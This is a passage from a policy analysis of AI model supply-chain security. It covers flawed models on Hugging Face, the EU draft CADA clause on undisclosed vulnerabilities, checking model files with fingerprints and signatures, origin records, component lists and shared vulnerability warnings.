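About 22% of the flagged models therefore appeared in public code. A mention does not prove that anyone ran the model, and the one mentioned most often is a test file that Hugging Face made for automated checks. The scanner's labels may also be wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how programmers used the models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's origin or digital fingerprint. In 553 of the 554 places they examined where programs loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw, the code met the conditions for the flaw to take effect, usually because the programmer had left out a safeguard or the loading tool did not offer one. The researchers did not run the programs, so these are opportunities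 for attack rather than confirmed attacks.

For example, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 apps. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models but had switched only four of them to the safer file format.

If the original developer repaired this model on Hugging Face, programs that always download the latest version would receive the repair. Programs set to use a particular version would keep the flawed one. Hugging Face recommends setting a particular version to protect users if someone later tampers with the model, but this precaution can also delay a repair. The repair would not change the 24 fine-tuned models, which other people control, or software packages that already contain a copy of the weights. Deleting the original would leave all these copies in use.

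The study covered only Hugging Face and GitHub, but a copy on ModelScope would have the same problem. Hugging Face cannot delete that copy, and may not know about it if the person who uploaded it changed the name. A fingerprint identifies an exact copy under any name, but fine-tuning changes the weights and so the fingerprint. Most of the difficulty in making repairs already exists on a single hub. Fragmentation adds to it mainly because another company has to learn of the flaw and agree to act.

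### CADA and undisclosed flaws

A host can only repair a flaw that someone tells it about. Governments sometimes learn of flaws before a repair exists and may use them for spying. To address this, the European Commission's draft of CADA requires a guarantee at levels 1, 2 and 3 that the owner's country has "no existing laws and practices" that oblige the provider to report unexploited flaws to the authorities. The health ministry's US-owned supplier would have to give this guarantee at level 1.

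China has had such a law since September 2021. Companies must report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also prohibit giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Western researchers have warned that Chinese intelligence agencies can see these reports before a fix is available. Later in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used around the world, and Alibaba reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

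The United States has no general equivalent. Companies may report flaws voluntarily to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. When government agencies find flaws themselves, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. So a US-owned provider could probably give the guarantee even if the US government knew of flaws in its software.

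It is less clear whether the word "practices" covers the reporting rules of FedRAMP, an American programme that has required cloud companies selling to federal agencies to report regularly on unrepaired flaws in those services. This is a condition of selling to the government rather than a duty on every company. The Commission should settle the question in the text, because level 1 relies on the provider's own declaration and a strict reading could exclude most large American providers.

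The clause is unlikely to slow the sharing of warnings much, because it does not prevent a company from voluntarily telling a software maker or another government about a flaw. Its cut-off also matches the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report flaws to European authorities within 24 hours only once attackers are actively exploiting them. The clause's main effect would be to exclude Chinese-controlled companies from almost all public-sector cloud contracts, however secure their services are.

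The protection is incomplete because it depends on who controls the provider, not on who wrote the software. A French cloud company could meet level 1 while using a Chinese component whose maker must report flaws to Beijing. The clause could also backfire if the United States began to require early reports so that defenders could prepare, because every US-owned provider would then lose level 1 unless the EU changed the rule. An exception for reports sent to the software's maker and to European authorities at the same time would preserve useful warnings without giving one government an advantage.

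### Checking one model file

Users can also protect themselves with checks that work in any country. Suppose a Dutch university fine-tunes a model to summarise doctors' letters. Hugging Face is offline, so the imaginary health ministry downloads the model from a French mirror and wants to know whether the copy is genuine.

Before release, the university runs the file through a standard calculation, SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint. It signs this fingerprint with a private key that only the university holds. The ministry repeats the calculation on its own copy and checks the signature with the university's public key. If anyone has changed even one number in the weights, the fingerprints will differ and the check will fail. The ministry should get the public key from the university rather than the mirror, because someone who replaced the file on the mirror could replace the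 key there too. The ministry then does not have to trust the mirror's operator or the country where the mirror is hosted.

The university can also publish an origin record, a signed statement of how it made the file. The record lists the fingerprints of the finished model, the original model and the training data, and the version of the training code. The ministry checks the record's signature, then checks that the finished model's fingerprint matches that of its own copy and that the record names the university's real project rather than one with a similar name. Finally, it looks up the original model in lists of known flaws. Without the record, it might not know which model to look up.

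A dangerous file can pass both checks. Microsoft (2026) found that the infected Red Hat packages carried genuine origin signatures because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's normal release system. The signatures correctly showed where the packages came from, but not that an intruder had changed the code before release. Requiring two people with separate credentials to approve each release would make this attack harder, since one stolen account would not be enough.

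A signature also cannot show that a model gives good answers or that nobody planted harmful examples in its training data. The origin record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. To confirm that the listed data produced these weights, the ministry would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and may not produce exactly the same weights.

### Component lists and shared warnings

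A software bill of materials lists every component in a program and its version. When Red Hat announced its 32 infected packages, an organisation with up-to-date lists could search them in minutes instead of inspecting each system. A list cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has reported, and it becomes misleading if the supplier does not update it with every release.

CADA would require these lists from level 2 upwards, but providers would have to show them only to the auditor, so the health ministry might still have to ask its provider whether a new warning affected it. The draft also applies the requirement to software, which EU law defines as computer code, so a provider could argue that it need not list the model weights. Legislators could fix both problems by giving customers access to the lists and naming models explicitly.

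Nguyen and colleagues find that AI models have no mature equivalent of Dependabot and similar warning tools. They recommend machine-readable warnings, along with records that link each model to those built from it. If one hub flagged the Dutch university's original model, other hubs could alert everyone using a model derived from it.

The warnings themselves need more than one host. Most of the world identifies software flaws by numbers from the CVE programme, which the US government funds. In April 2025 the programme's contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. The following month the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database, which also records the CVE numbers. Other databases can copy the same warnings, so users still receive them if one service fails. Without common numbers, a hospital might not realise that an American and a European warning describe the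 same flaw. Hubs could exchange the fingerprints of malicious files in the same way, and each could decide under its own law whether to block the files.

Copying the packages themselves takes more caution, because a mirror that copies everything immediately will also copy malware. Red Hat disclosed its attack three days after the break-in, so a mirror that waited a week before accepting new versions could have avoided the infected packages. But a week's wait would also have delayed urgent security fixes, and ANSSI estimates that attackers typically need less than a week to exploit an unpatched flaw. A European mirror could delay ordinary updates and approve security fixes sooner, provided that it has enough staff to check them.
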